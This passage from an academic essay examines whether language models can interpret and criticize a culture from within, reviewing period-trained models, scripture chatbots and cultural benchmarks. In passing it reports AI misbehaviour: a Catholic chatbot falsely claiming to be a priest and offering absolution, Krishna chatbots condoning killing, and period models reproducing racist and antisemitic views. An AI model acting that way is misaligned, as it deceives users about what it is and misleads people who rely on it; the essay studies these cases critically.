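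A date cutoff is harder to apply to Chinese texts because the open collections of classical works have no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, initially tried to date each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liang was among the most influential critics of China's old order, so a model trained on that corpus could have learned criticism of that order from a later era.

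Liu had an AI model date the books again, deleted suspicious paragraphs, and trained a model with 983 million parameters on the remaining 12,262 books. Some later text remains, including 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic. Such notes are especially problematic for interpretation, because Chinese scholars traditionally interpreted their classics through commentary, and a modern editor's note can look just like an old one. On court annals compiled after the cutoff, the model's prediction error was 0.96 times that of a modern model for events up to 1820, but 1.33 times for events after 1840. The ratio rose gradually from a low in the 1770s and faster from the 1820s, just after the end of the court records that dominate the corpus's later material. The model's actual cutoff is therefore nearer 1820 than 1840.

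### What period models reproduce about right and wrong

Developers often say that a period model reproduces the moral views of its sources, but few have measured this. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth claim in *History LLMs* that time-locked models such as their Ranke-4B reproduce a period's normative judgments more reliably, but they offer no figures. Liu warns that Lüshi-1840 reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, but none of the paper's tests examine this.

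*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish print from before 1918, gives an example of models reproducing the prejudices of their source texts. Two models were asked to continue the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one produced a stock figure of the antisemitic press, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographer and made up contradictory statistics about the number of Jews. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt was itself a phrase of the period's press, so they show only that a prompt can bring out the prejudice. Many of Galicia's Jews wrote in Yiddish, Hebrew or German, so a Polish corpus is also likely to contain more accusations against Jews than replies by them.

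*TimeCapsule* (2026) looked at associations between words instead, mapping fifty terms connected with civilization and empire in a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. In a modern comparison model, "progress" was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine", while in the period model it was closer to words about domination. But as with the cloaks and pledges, such associations don't show who was speaking, because both supporters and critics of the empire wrote about progress and domination together.

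The most direct evidence about moral judgment comes from an experiment designed to study living people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to talkie would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. They adapted 12 questions from long-running opinion surveys into sentences for the model to complete with a verdict and a reason. One was about a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can support the household.

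talkie completed the sentence on spanking a child who misbehaves with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It called the death penalty for murder justifiable too, and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". These are recognizably norms of the period, with reasons that many people then gave for them. But the researchers drew many answers to each item, discarded unclear ones, and favored the position that came up most often. That is sensible for a guessing game, but it hides how often talkie disagreed with itself, and a critic would want to see those minority answers.

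In the experiment, 240 British and American participants tried to predict the verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. Participants who used talkie then lowered their rating from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who used GPT-5.5 barely changed theirs.

The participants' free conversations with talkie are more relevant to criticism. They asked it whether women were men's equals and whether all races were equal, and they often pointed out that its judgments about particular groups contradicted the equality it endorsed in the abstract. Walzer's critics work with this kind of contradiction between an ideal people profess and what they say about women or foreigners. Both the ideal and the conflicting judgments appeared in talkie's output, but in these exchanges the participants connected them.

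The contradiction may not come entirely from the texts of the period. English writers had praised equality for centuries by 1930, so talkie could easily have learned to endorse it from them. But a modern model also scored talkie's answers and supplied half of its practice conversations, which might have strengthened the endorsement. Asking the same questions of the version of talkie that was only pretrained would help separate the two explanations.

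### Chatbots that quote scripture

Believers already treat their religion's texts as a distinct body of writing, which suits the same experiment, but scripture can be far too short to train a model to write. The Bhagavad Gita, for example, has about 700 verses. Developers of scripture chatbots therefore usually start with a general model and give it relevant verses, or tell it to answer in a religious voice. Because the general model was also trained on other texts, these chatbots don't test what a model can learn from scripture alone.

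In early 2023 Indian developers released several chatbots, most of them using OpenAI's models, that answered questions in the voice of Krishna, the god who speaks in the Gita. The news site Rest of World tried them and reported that three condoned killing when it was a person's duty. The poem provides a basis for this, since Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives. But Krishna is speaking to a soldier before a particular battle, and Hindus have argued for centuries about how far his advice extends. Gandhi read the battle as a struggle within the soul, while his assassin, Nathuram Godse, cited Arjuna's example in defense of violence. A chatbot that turns the passage into general advice gives one disputed reading without mentioning the dispute.

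In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organization that defends Catholic teaching, released a chatbot presented as a priest named Father Justin. It told one user that a baby could be baptized in Gatorade, though the Church requires water. It also claimed to be a real priest and offered a user absolution. The organization removed the clerical title within days. The Gatorade answer was a failure of part 1, knowing the stated norms. The absolution would have been wrong even if its wording had been doctrinally perfect, because only a priest can give it.

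The first version of Kyoto University's BuddhaBot, from 2021, matched a user's question to passages from early Buddhist scriptures. It was therefore unlikely to invent doctrine, but it couldn't explain how a passage applied to the user's problem. A 2023 version used GPT-4 to add explanations, which made it more helpful but introduced a model trained on far more than Buddhist texts. Underwood and colleagues expect a similar compromise between authenticity and conversational ability in period models, because texts from 1914, for example, contain no answers to questions from the twenty-first century.

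Human ratings of such systems mostly measure whether an answer keeps to its source. In a 2025 study, Zahra Khalila and colleagues had people rate how 13 open models answered questions about the Quran using retrieved descriptions of its chapters. One small Llama model scored 4.6 out of 5 for faithfulness to the retrieved text and 4.9 for relevance. A chatbot could score this well by accurately repeating one commentator's view.

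### Tests of religious law

Knowledge of religious law is easier to test, because many questions have an accepted answer. In "Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning" (2025), Abdessalam Bouchekif and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on Islamic inheritance. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 got more than 90% right. ALLaM and Fanar, Arabic-focused models from Saudi Arabia and Qatar, scored below 50%, as did models from the Llama and Mistral families. o3 and Gemini 2.5 were built for step-by-step reasoning, which may matter more here than familiarity with Arab life, because inheritance law requires a lot of arithmetic.

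Even the arithmetic can depend on interpretation. Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband and two full sisters. The Quranic shares are one half for the husband and two thirds for the sisters together, which is more than the whole estate:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} = \frac{7}{6}$$

If a woman leaves a husband entitled to 1/2 of her estate and sisters entitled to 2/3, the shares add up to more than the whole. Sunni jurists reduce every share in proportion, so the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7. Twelver Shia jurists keep the husband's half and leave the sisters the other half. A model that answers 3/7 for the husband has applied the Sunni rule correctly, but a test with one right answer can't show whether the model can also report that other Muslims read the same verses differently.

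In "Sacred or Synthetic?" (2025), Farah Atif and colleagues took account of some of this disagreement by testing models' rulings separately for each of the four main Sunni schools. GPT-4o was the most accurate. All the models did worse in Arabic than in English, although Arabic is the language of the Quran and of most classical Islamic law.

These tests cover part 1 of interpretive access and the more settled cases of part 2, applying norms to new cases. They don't include questions about whether a rule serves the religion's own ideals. In 1930 the Tunisian reformer Tahar Haddad argued that giving a daughter half a son's share of an inheritance had suited the conditions of early Islam, and that Islam's commitment to justice allowed the rule to change. Many scholars condemned him, and Muslims still disagree about the issue. A model could answer every inheritance question correctly and still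 be unable to construct Haddad's argument or the best reply to it.

### A test using a later reform

Researchers have tested whether models sound like a period and, to some extent, whether they can state its norms or a religion's rulings. None of this work has tested whether a period model can criticize its own society. Arguing from a tradition's ideals against its practices is a different ability, which a period model could be used to test. The test would need a reform whose supporters appealed to old ideals, using an argument that nobody made until after the model's training cutoff. If the model produced that argument, it couldn't be repeating the reformers.

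Most famous reforms are unsuitable because English writers attacked slavery and the subjection of women long before 1913. Foot-binding would pose a similar problem for Lüshi-1840, because Li Ruzhen had mocked the custom in an 1820s novel that imagined a country where men's feet were bound.

Access to buildings is a better candidate. In 1996 George Lane, who could not walk, was summoned to a Tennessee courthouse that had no elevator. He crawled up two flights of stairs to his first hearing. At the second he refused to crawl or be carried, and the authorities arrested him for failing to appear. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that he could sue the state, relying partly on the right to due process and an accused person's right to be present at trial. Americans had professed both ideals, and built courthouses with stairs, since long before 1913. But the argument that stairs, rather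 than his legs, exclude a man like Lane became prominent only in the 1970s, through disability activists.

A researcher would first search the corpus for that argument and anything close to it. This is necessary because a leaked volume of the House *Journal* from 1990, for example, could include the passage of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Then she would give the model a case in which a mill hand who has lost his legs receives a summons to an upstairs courtroom, and the county fines him for not attending. She would ask what, if anything, the county did wrong by the country's own principles.

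The prompt should be in period prose. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The prompt must also not give away the argument. One version might only describe the case, another might add that the county is proud of a court open to every citizen, and a third might say outright that the stairs kept the man out. Producing the argument from the third version would show much less than producing it from the first.

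A kind answer alone shouldn't count as success. Writers before 1913 expressed a great deal of pity for disabled people, so a model may well suggest that the neighbors carry the man upstairs or that the judge excuse the fine. A connected critic would say that the county had broken its own promise by holding court where some citizens couldn't go. The researcher should also ask for the best defense of the county, to see whether the model can distinguish apologetic readings from critical ones.

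Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- A man who missed his hearing because he overslept. If judges accept a criticism of the county in 15 of 100 answers about the stairs and 14 of 100 about the oversleeper, the model is just inclined to blame counties.
- A reform that people had already argued for by the cutoff, such as the abolition of slavery. If the model can't reproduce an argument it has read many times, its failure on the stairs shows only that it is weak.
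- A modern model of the same size. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, offers one with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Its results would show how often such a model gives the argument after reading text written since the reformers made it.

The researcher should run the test before and after post-training, in case a modern judge used in post-training has taught the model to find fault with the past. A clear success before post-training would be strong evidence that texts can supply part 3 of interpretive access, at least for one ideal. A failure would be weaker evidence that they cannot, because a larger model trained on the same texts might succeed.

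The remaining difficulty is deciding who should judge the model's arguments. Walzer gives that role to members of the culture, but everyone who was an adult in 1913 is dead. Historians could compare the model's arguments with those of real reformers from the period, without knowing which were which, though Underwood and colleagues' experts found it hard to agree even on plausibility.

If a model is trained on the texts of a living religion, followers of that religion could judge its interpretations. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that everyone is free to adopt the religion he believes to be true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council affirmed a right to religious freedom, partly by appealing to the old doctrine that nobody may be forced to believe. Researchers could train a model mostly on Catholic writing from before 1930, leaving out Locke and other Protestants who had made similar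 arguments, and ask it how the state should treat other faiths. Catholics could then judge whether its arguments were faithful to their tradition. But most Catholics today grew up with the council's answer, so they may find an argument faithful because the Church has already taught it to them.

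## Tests of how well models interpret a culture

General-purpose models are easier to test than period models, because people who live in a culture today can write the questions and judge the answers. Most existing tests cover customs and etiquette, which belong to parts 1 and 2 of interpretive access (knowing a tradition's norms and applying them to new cases). Far fewer cover part 3 (telling apologetic readings from critical ones). Evidence on part 4 (whether members recognize a criticism as theirs) comes mainly from studies designed for other purposes.

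### Questions about customs

*BLEnD* (2024) describes a collection of 15,000 short questions about everyday life in different countries. Local people wrote many of them, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. Native speakers from each country who had lived there for more than half their lives then answered the questions. They often disagreed, and on average 3.16 out of five people gave the most common answer to a question.

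A 2026 competition used an extended version of these questions. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), by one of the competing teams, describes two tracks. In one, systems wrote short answers in the local language, and in the other they answered multiple-choice questions in English whose four options each represented a different country or region. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) reports the scores. In what appear to be the multiple-choice results for the original countries, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 77% right on Ethiopia and 97% on Britain, while the best system averaged 98.5% overall. The two leading systems both did worst on North Korea, at roughly 92% and 95%, which is unsurprising because North Koreans publish so little online.

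A system can get 98% on questions about which a culture's members agree only 63% of the time, because the wrong options come from other countries. If a question asks what South Koreans eat on a certain holiday, and the options are dishes from Korea, Mexico, Iran and Greece, the system only has to match a dish to a country. It can do that even though Korean families differ over what to serve.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has the same weakness. It contains 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. People described situations from their own experience, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues, and an AI assistant helped turn these into questions that were difficult for other models. Five people from each place, who had spent most of their first 18 years there, checked the answers and could choose more than one.

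OpenAI's o1 answered 89.6% of the questions correctly when it chose among four options, close to the human score of 92.4%. But a program that never saw the question, and simply picked the option most closely associated with the country's name, got 40.4%, when random guessing would get 25%. Chiu and colleagues therefore made a harder version, in which a model judged each of the four options true or false separately and got credit only if all four judgments were right. o1's score fell to 61.4%. Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, its score would be

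$$0.885^4 \approx 0.61$$

so o1 may have been right about individual options nearly as often as it was right about whole questions in the easy version.

The results for questions with several correct answers are more relevant to interpretation. For example, people in China usually eat with chopsticks, but they also use spoons. The models averaged 20.9% on such questions, compared with 49.6% on questions with one right answer, while the gap for people was only 6.1 points. The models tended to choose the best-known answer and reject the others. These models are no longer current, and newer ones would probably do better. But the same tendency would be a serious fault in a critic, who has to consider an ideal's secondary meanings.

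*NormAd* (2024) comes closer to part 2, because it uses short stories instead of facts. Typically, a person in the story follows or breaks a rule of etiquette, and the model says whether the behavior is socially acceptable. The dataset has 2,615 stories from 75 countries. The model may be given the rule itself, the country and an abstract value, or only the country's name. This is a good design because comparing the three conditions helps show where a model fails. A model given the rule needs little more than reading comprehension, but one given the country and a value, such as respect for elders, must work out what the value requires in this case.

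The scoring is less satisfactory. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, points out that the right answer to 30.5% of the stories is "neither". The benchmark's designers meant this answer to show that the rule comes from another part of the world and doesn't apply. But a model gets the same credit if it answers "neither" because it can't find a relevant norm or thinks the case is ambiguous. The audit recommends scoring separately whether a norm bears on an action and whether the action complies with it. Applying the law of the pledge requires both decisions. A reader has to decide whether the law covers a laborer's phone as well as his cloak, and then whether a lender who returns it at midnight has obeyed.

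NormAd also leaves out much of what social critics write about. Its instructions for composing rules describe discrimination and inequality as "deeply rooted in some cultures" but forbid any rule that contains them. This precaution is understandable, because a benchmark shouldn't reward a model for approving of discrimination. But it means a high score shows only that a model can apply the harmless part of a culture's norms.

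### What a fixed answer leaves out

Suppose someone had written a benchmark at Beth-El in the eighth century BC. One question asks what God wants most from Israel, and the options include sacrifices at the shrine and justice for the poor. If five worshippers checked the answer and four chose sacrifices, Amos would get the question wrong and the priest Amaziah would get it right. If the vote had been three to two, a filter like CulturalBench's would have removed the question.

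The filter keeps an answer only if at least four of the five checkers chose it, which reduced more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. Many of the discarded questions were presumably unclear or too obscure for the checkers to answer. But the filter also removes any question that divides a society, and it raises the human score because only questions with broad agreement remain. This hardly matters when testing knowledge of table manners, but the discarded questions would be the most useful ones for testing a model on an ideal such as equality.

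Scoring against a fixed answer can also make a model look better informed than any member of the culture. In BLEnD, the average person gave the most common answer 63.2% of the time. A model that always gave that answer would score 100% by that standard, but it would never express the views behind the other 36.8% of answers. Its score would not show whether it could identify those views or explain people's reasons for them.

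AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, trace this problem to how benchmark designers think about culture. They examined 20 benchmarks in detail and found six recurring flaws. Designers rely on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban, treat nations as cultures, and take a few paid annotators as representative of a whole people. They also reduce moral reasoning to survey scales, assume that members of a culture agree, and present situations without their history. One benchmark, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. AlKhamissi and colleagues list NormAd among the benchmarks that assume consensus, whereas anthropologists regard disagreement as a basic feature of cultural life. They don't list CulturalBench, although its filter seems to assume consensus too.

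Comparing 29 models requires answers that a program can mark, and contested questions don't have them. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the flaws they criticize come from a wish to measure things at scale. They suggest recording disputes as data, by keeping each annotator's reasons and asking communities which disagreements matter to them. They also suggest comparing how lawyers, believers, activists and ordinary speakers use concepts such as freedom, kinship and authority. They have not built such a benchmark, but it would test whether a model knows the competing readings of an ideal, which is the first half of part 3.

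There is some evidence that people disagree more about a culture's ideals than about its customs. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models process cultural norms internally, had three people rate records that each paired a norm with a value. Pairs of raters gave identical ratings 68.7% of the time for the norm but only 47.2% for the value. These figures are rough, because only 38 records had value ratings from at least two people, but they fit Walzer's view that people who follow the same rule can still argue about its purpose.

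Researchers increasingly use a model to score answers, which lets them ask more open-ended questions. *CRISP* (2026) tests whether a model behaves appropriately in 222 situations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores each response from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, human raters agreed with one another at 0.700 and with the judge at 0.732, so the judge is about as reliable as another person. But the judge is given the relevant norm as a reference, so it would probably give a low score to a response that politely argued against the norm from the culture's own principles. The agreement shows that people and the judge can both recognize compliance with a norm, but not that either would recognize good criticism of one.

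### Local rules and universal ones

A critic also has to know which of his standards are local and which belong to Walzer's minimal code. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a very similar distinction in *ScopeBench*. They collected 975 norms they consider universal, such as the prohibition of torture, and 2,348 that each belong to one of 49 countries. Researchers from those countries contributed many of the local norms, and three reviewers checked each one.

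The team tested 21 models, including several from 2026. When the models only had to label a norm as universal or local, none called more than 7.6% of the local norms universal. The opposite error varied much more. One of Meta's Llama 4 models called 0.2% of the universal norms local, while GPT-4.1 called 70% of them local. Six Llama and Mistral models were more than 97% accurate overall.

The models did much worse when they had to use this knowledge. In another task, each model assessed the accuracy of statements that were mistaken about how widely a norm applies. A statement might present a Chinese table custom as a duty for everyone. The six models that had labeled the norms almost perfectly still responded to 40–42% of the statements in ways the study calls "harmful", meaning that they accepted the mistake or corrected it wrongly. Most of these responses would therefore only have misled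 somebody about manners. Even so, the gap between the two tasks is a reason not to infer part 2 from part 1.

Some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself. Liang and colleagues give the example of a norm against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which they attribute to China, where it recalls a funeral rite. Japanese people have the same taboo for much the same reason. In one task, models judged separately whether each norm was tied to each of several countries, and they chose a wrong country for up to 33% of the local norms. If the benchmark attributes a shared norm like this one to China and a model also links it to Japan, the test counts an error where a Japanese reader would see none.

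A more serious question is whether the norms labeled universal really are. Only 176 of them come from human-rights documents, while 647 come from existing tests of safety and ethics. Liang and colleagues cite Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday moral rules, as one source, and AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize that collection for inheriting the biases of Reddit's users. Reviewers with varied backgrounds had to confirm that each norm was universal, but a model that calls one of them local may still sometimes be right. Like the Spaniards in Central America, the designer of a benchmark risks mistaking his own values for universal ones.

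Walzer would also object to making the two labels mutually exclusive, because he thinks even the prohibition of murder depends on local meanings. Much social criticism concerns norms like this, which are universal in outline but local in detail, and ScopeBench has no label for them.

### Judging a reading

Dörpinghaus and Tiemann wanted to test interpretation itself, using Schiller's poem "Ode to Joy", a passage from the Acts of the Apostles, part of Kant's essay on enlightenment, and the sentence "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". They asked four models, ten times each, to divide every text into units of meaning and count its actors. They assumed that a coherent interpreter would give nearly the same result each time, and they did not score full readings of the texts. The table shows how many units the models found in the passage from Acts, which has 25 verses and tells three stories.

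| Model | German text, range (median) | English text, range (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6–8 (7) | 8–24 (10) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 21–22 (21) | 7–10 (10) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6–14 (9) | 5–6 (6) |
| Mistral 7B | 8–24 (12) | 18–19 (18) |

ChatGPT-4 was very consistent within each language but found twice as many units in German as in English, and nothing in the passage seems to explain the difference. Qwen did worse on Schiller's poem, where its counts ranged from 7 to 83 units. These models had no settled way of dividing a text.

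Dörpinghaus and Tiemann's study gives fairly good evidence that some older models were unstable in a preliminary step, but little evidence about how well they interpret. Biblical commentators also divide chapters differently, and the study did not give the task to human readers for comparison. Consistency isn't a sign of insight either. Mistral's model, by far the smallest of the four, found exactly 13 actors in the English passage all ten times. A model could count the same actors every time and still misunderstand what they were doing, or divide a psalm in three different ways and explain it well each time.

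People who judge a model's interpretations may simply reward the ones they already hold. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose a way around this, based on the observation that a reader can find an interpretation well supported without agreeing with it. Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which an elderly woman, Madam Bæk, reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem, then describes ordinary streets without any gold or precious stones. One scholar might connect the image with her failing health and approaching death. Another might find it gently comic, because she inspects heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Each can accept that the other's reading accounts for the text, and both can reject a third reading that relies on an invented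 quotation.

Hershcovich and colleagues would have experts judge three things separately, in this order: whether a response contains identifiable errors, how well it connects accurate evidence to its interpretation and deals with the alternatives, and how plausible they find the interpretation. The team would keep each expert's scores and reasons instead of averaging the scores. This would solve the problem at Beth-El, because Amaziah could rate Amos's ranking of justice above sacrifice as implausible and still have to concede that the texts about Egypt, the pledge and the Sabbath support it.

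They also want to test how a model responds to criticism, because a model can become so compliant that it gives up a good reading whenever someone objects. The test would therefore include both good and bad objections. A connected critic must also be able to keep a good reading when others object, since the people he criticizes will certainly do so.

The proposal is promising but untested, and Hershcovich and colleagues say experiments must establish whether experts can make these judgments reliably. It also makes literary scholars the judges. They may know the texts better than anyone, but Walzer gives that role to a society's members in general, and scholars' own conventions can exclude people. A panel judging interpretations of a society's ideals would need other members of that society, such as debtors, as well as scholars.

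Kommers and colleagues give a more general argument for such methods in *Computational hermeneutics*, based on situatedness, plurality and ambiguity. Situatedness means that a text has meaning only in a context and that every interpretation takes some point of view. They argue that this holds for a model too, however much text it was trained on, and want evaluators to identify the model's point of view. Plurality means that several readings can be valid at once, since one community may see another's values as bias. Ambiguity means that readings naturally conflict and that a good interpreter sometimes leaves the conflict unresolved, whereas most benchmarks treat it as noise to remove.

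Kommers and colleagues recommend that evaluators hold extended exchanges with a model instead of scoring single answers, study how people and models interpret together, and judge whether a response suits its setting. Researchers have tried parts of this separately. Kommers and colleagues cite a study in which models seemed to build relationships with users only after several turns of conversation, which a one-question test would have missed, and a benchmark of cultural expectations with more than 10,000 human annotations. They do not run a test of their own, and none of the precedents, as they describe them, measures whether a model has interpreted an ideal well.

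In a related proposal that gives models a larger role, *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) calls for them to write thick descriptions, in Geertz's sense, for institutions that now rely on numbers. Its standard example of what numbers miss is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous seas to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the transactions would not show that the point was honor and standing. The proposal depends on models being able to write such descriptions well, which Kommers and colleagues treat as an open question for experiments.

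Some relevant evidence concerns dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a message to a chosen group. Models have had some success in telling coded uses from innocent ones. Amos's remark about the garments worked in a somewhat similar way, because only people who knew the law could recognize the accusation. Detecting a coded phrase is easier than composing a criticism that depends on one, but the results suggest that models can learn from text some of what insiders understand.

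### What readers' approval shows

Part 4 requires members to recognize a criticism as theirs. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people rate moral arguments without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations as better than people's on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked to guess the source of each evaluation, they did better than chance, possibly because the model's answers seemed too good.

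In "AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise" (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. Appiah is an unusually skilled interpreter of ordinary moral ideas, which made this a demanding comparison. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. This shows at least that a model can write about right and wrong in terms many Americans find acceptable.

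But people also accept advice for reasons unrelated to its content. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgments even when it came with no argument. That advice contained no interpretation of their values for them to recognize. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated model advisors as more persuasive than human ones, by 6.0 to 4.5 when the advisors were helpful and by 5.3 to 4.4 when their helpfulness was mixed.

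Even sincere and well-informed approval would be weak evidence that a model can criticize. People like to hear that they are living up to their ideals, so a reading that defends them will often please them more than a critical one. The priest Amaziah told the king that the land could not bear Amos's words (Amos 7:10), and a crowd asked to rate the two men might well have rated Amaziah higher. Post-training makes this worse because developers reward models for answers that raters prefer, so a high rating is partly evidence that the training worked. The studies of moral advice also mostly use other people's dilemmas, so readers have nothing to lose by agreeing.

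Low ratings don't show that a criticism is good, because people also dislike ignorant or unfair criticism. Members' counterarguments, like those Locke's Protestant opponents had to make, would be more informative. A researcher could show a model's criticism to members who support the practice and ask them to reply. If they argue about what their ideal requires, they have treated the criticism as a reading of that ideal, even if they reject it. If they answer that the writer doesn't understand them, the criticism has probably failed part 4.

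The researcher could also tell half of the participants that a model wrote the criticism. Suppose 60% of those who aren't told argue about the ideal, but only 25% of those who are told do so. Both groups read the same words, so the 35-point difference must come from what people think of the speaker. Comparing the groups would separate the quality of an interpretation from the speaker's right to voice it, which ordinary ratings combine.

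### A model posing as a member

An imitation game would test fluency more strictly than ratings do, because the judge can ask follow-up questions. Collins and Evans regard the game as a measure of how far a person or a computer is embedded in a form of life. They warn that the game is harder to run than it looks and that their early designs gave noisy results. In the late 1980s, Collins tried and failed to show with such games that women are better than men at detecting men who pretend to be women.

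Researchers have tested models in several kinds of imitation game, but nobody seems to have published one in which a model poses as a member of a culture and members of that culture judge it. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a model impersonates a single person. A friend or colleague of one of the researchers chats with both the researcher and a model that draws on ten years of the researcher's personal messages, then has to decide which is which. This tests knowledge of one person's life, using private records of a kind that could not exist for a culture.

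Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported another close case in 2025, a Turing test in which judges had to tell a person from a model in a five-minute conversation. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as a young person familiar with internet culture, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that instruction. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference came from its manner.

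In a game about culture, Jordanian judges might pick out the model because they notice that it is a machine, rather than that it is foreign. One precaution is to have a person edit all the answers to remove obvious signs of style, as the organizers did when Collins posed as a physicist. Another is to include human pretenders, ideally a foreign scholar who has read widely about Jordan but never lived there. Like the model, she knows the country through texts, but she also has experience of human life. If judges detect the model much more often than the scholar, relying on texts can't by itself explain the difference.

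The test also needs many judges. If 100 judges all guess, each with an even chance of being right, about 40 to 60 of them will be right in 95% of games. A result of 58 could therefore come from a perfect imitation or from judges who can often detect the model. Showing that a model had passed would take several hundred judges from different classes and regions, since a model might convince lawyers in Amman but not farmers.

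Passing such a game would be good evidence for part 1, and for part 2 if the judges asked about unfamiliar cases. It would also show that a model can talk as members do, which part 4 requires. It would show very little about part 3, because Amos, Amaziah and any lender at the shrine would all have passed as Israelites. If the judges favor whoever sounds most typical, the apologist may even do better than the dissenter, who can strike other members as not quite one of them.

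To test part 3, the judge could ask both players for the most serious charge against their own community by its own standards. A second panel, including people who profit from the practice and people who suffer from it, would then score how well supported each charge is separately from whether they agree with it, as Hershcovich and colleagues propose. The choice of charge could also show how well a player understands the community's standards. For example, a foreign visitor to Beth-El could have seen that some people lived in hovels, but only someone who knew the law of the pledge would have seen anything wrong with the garments beside the altar.
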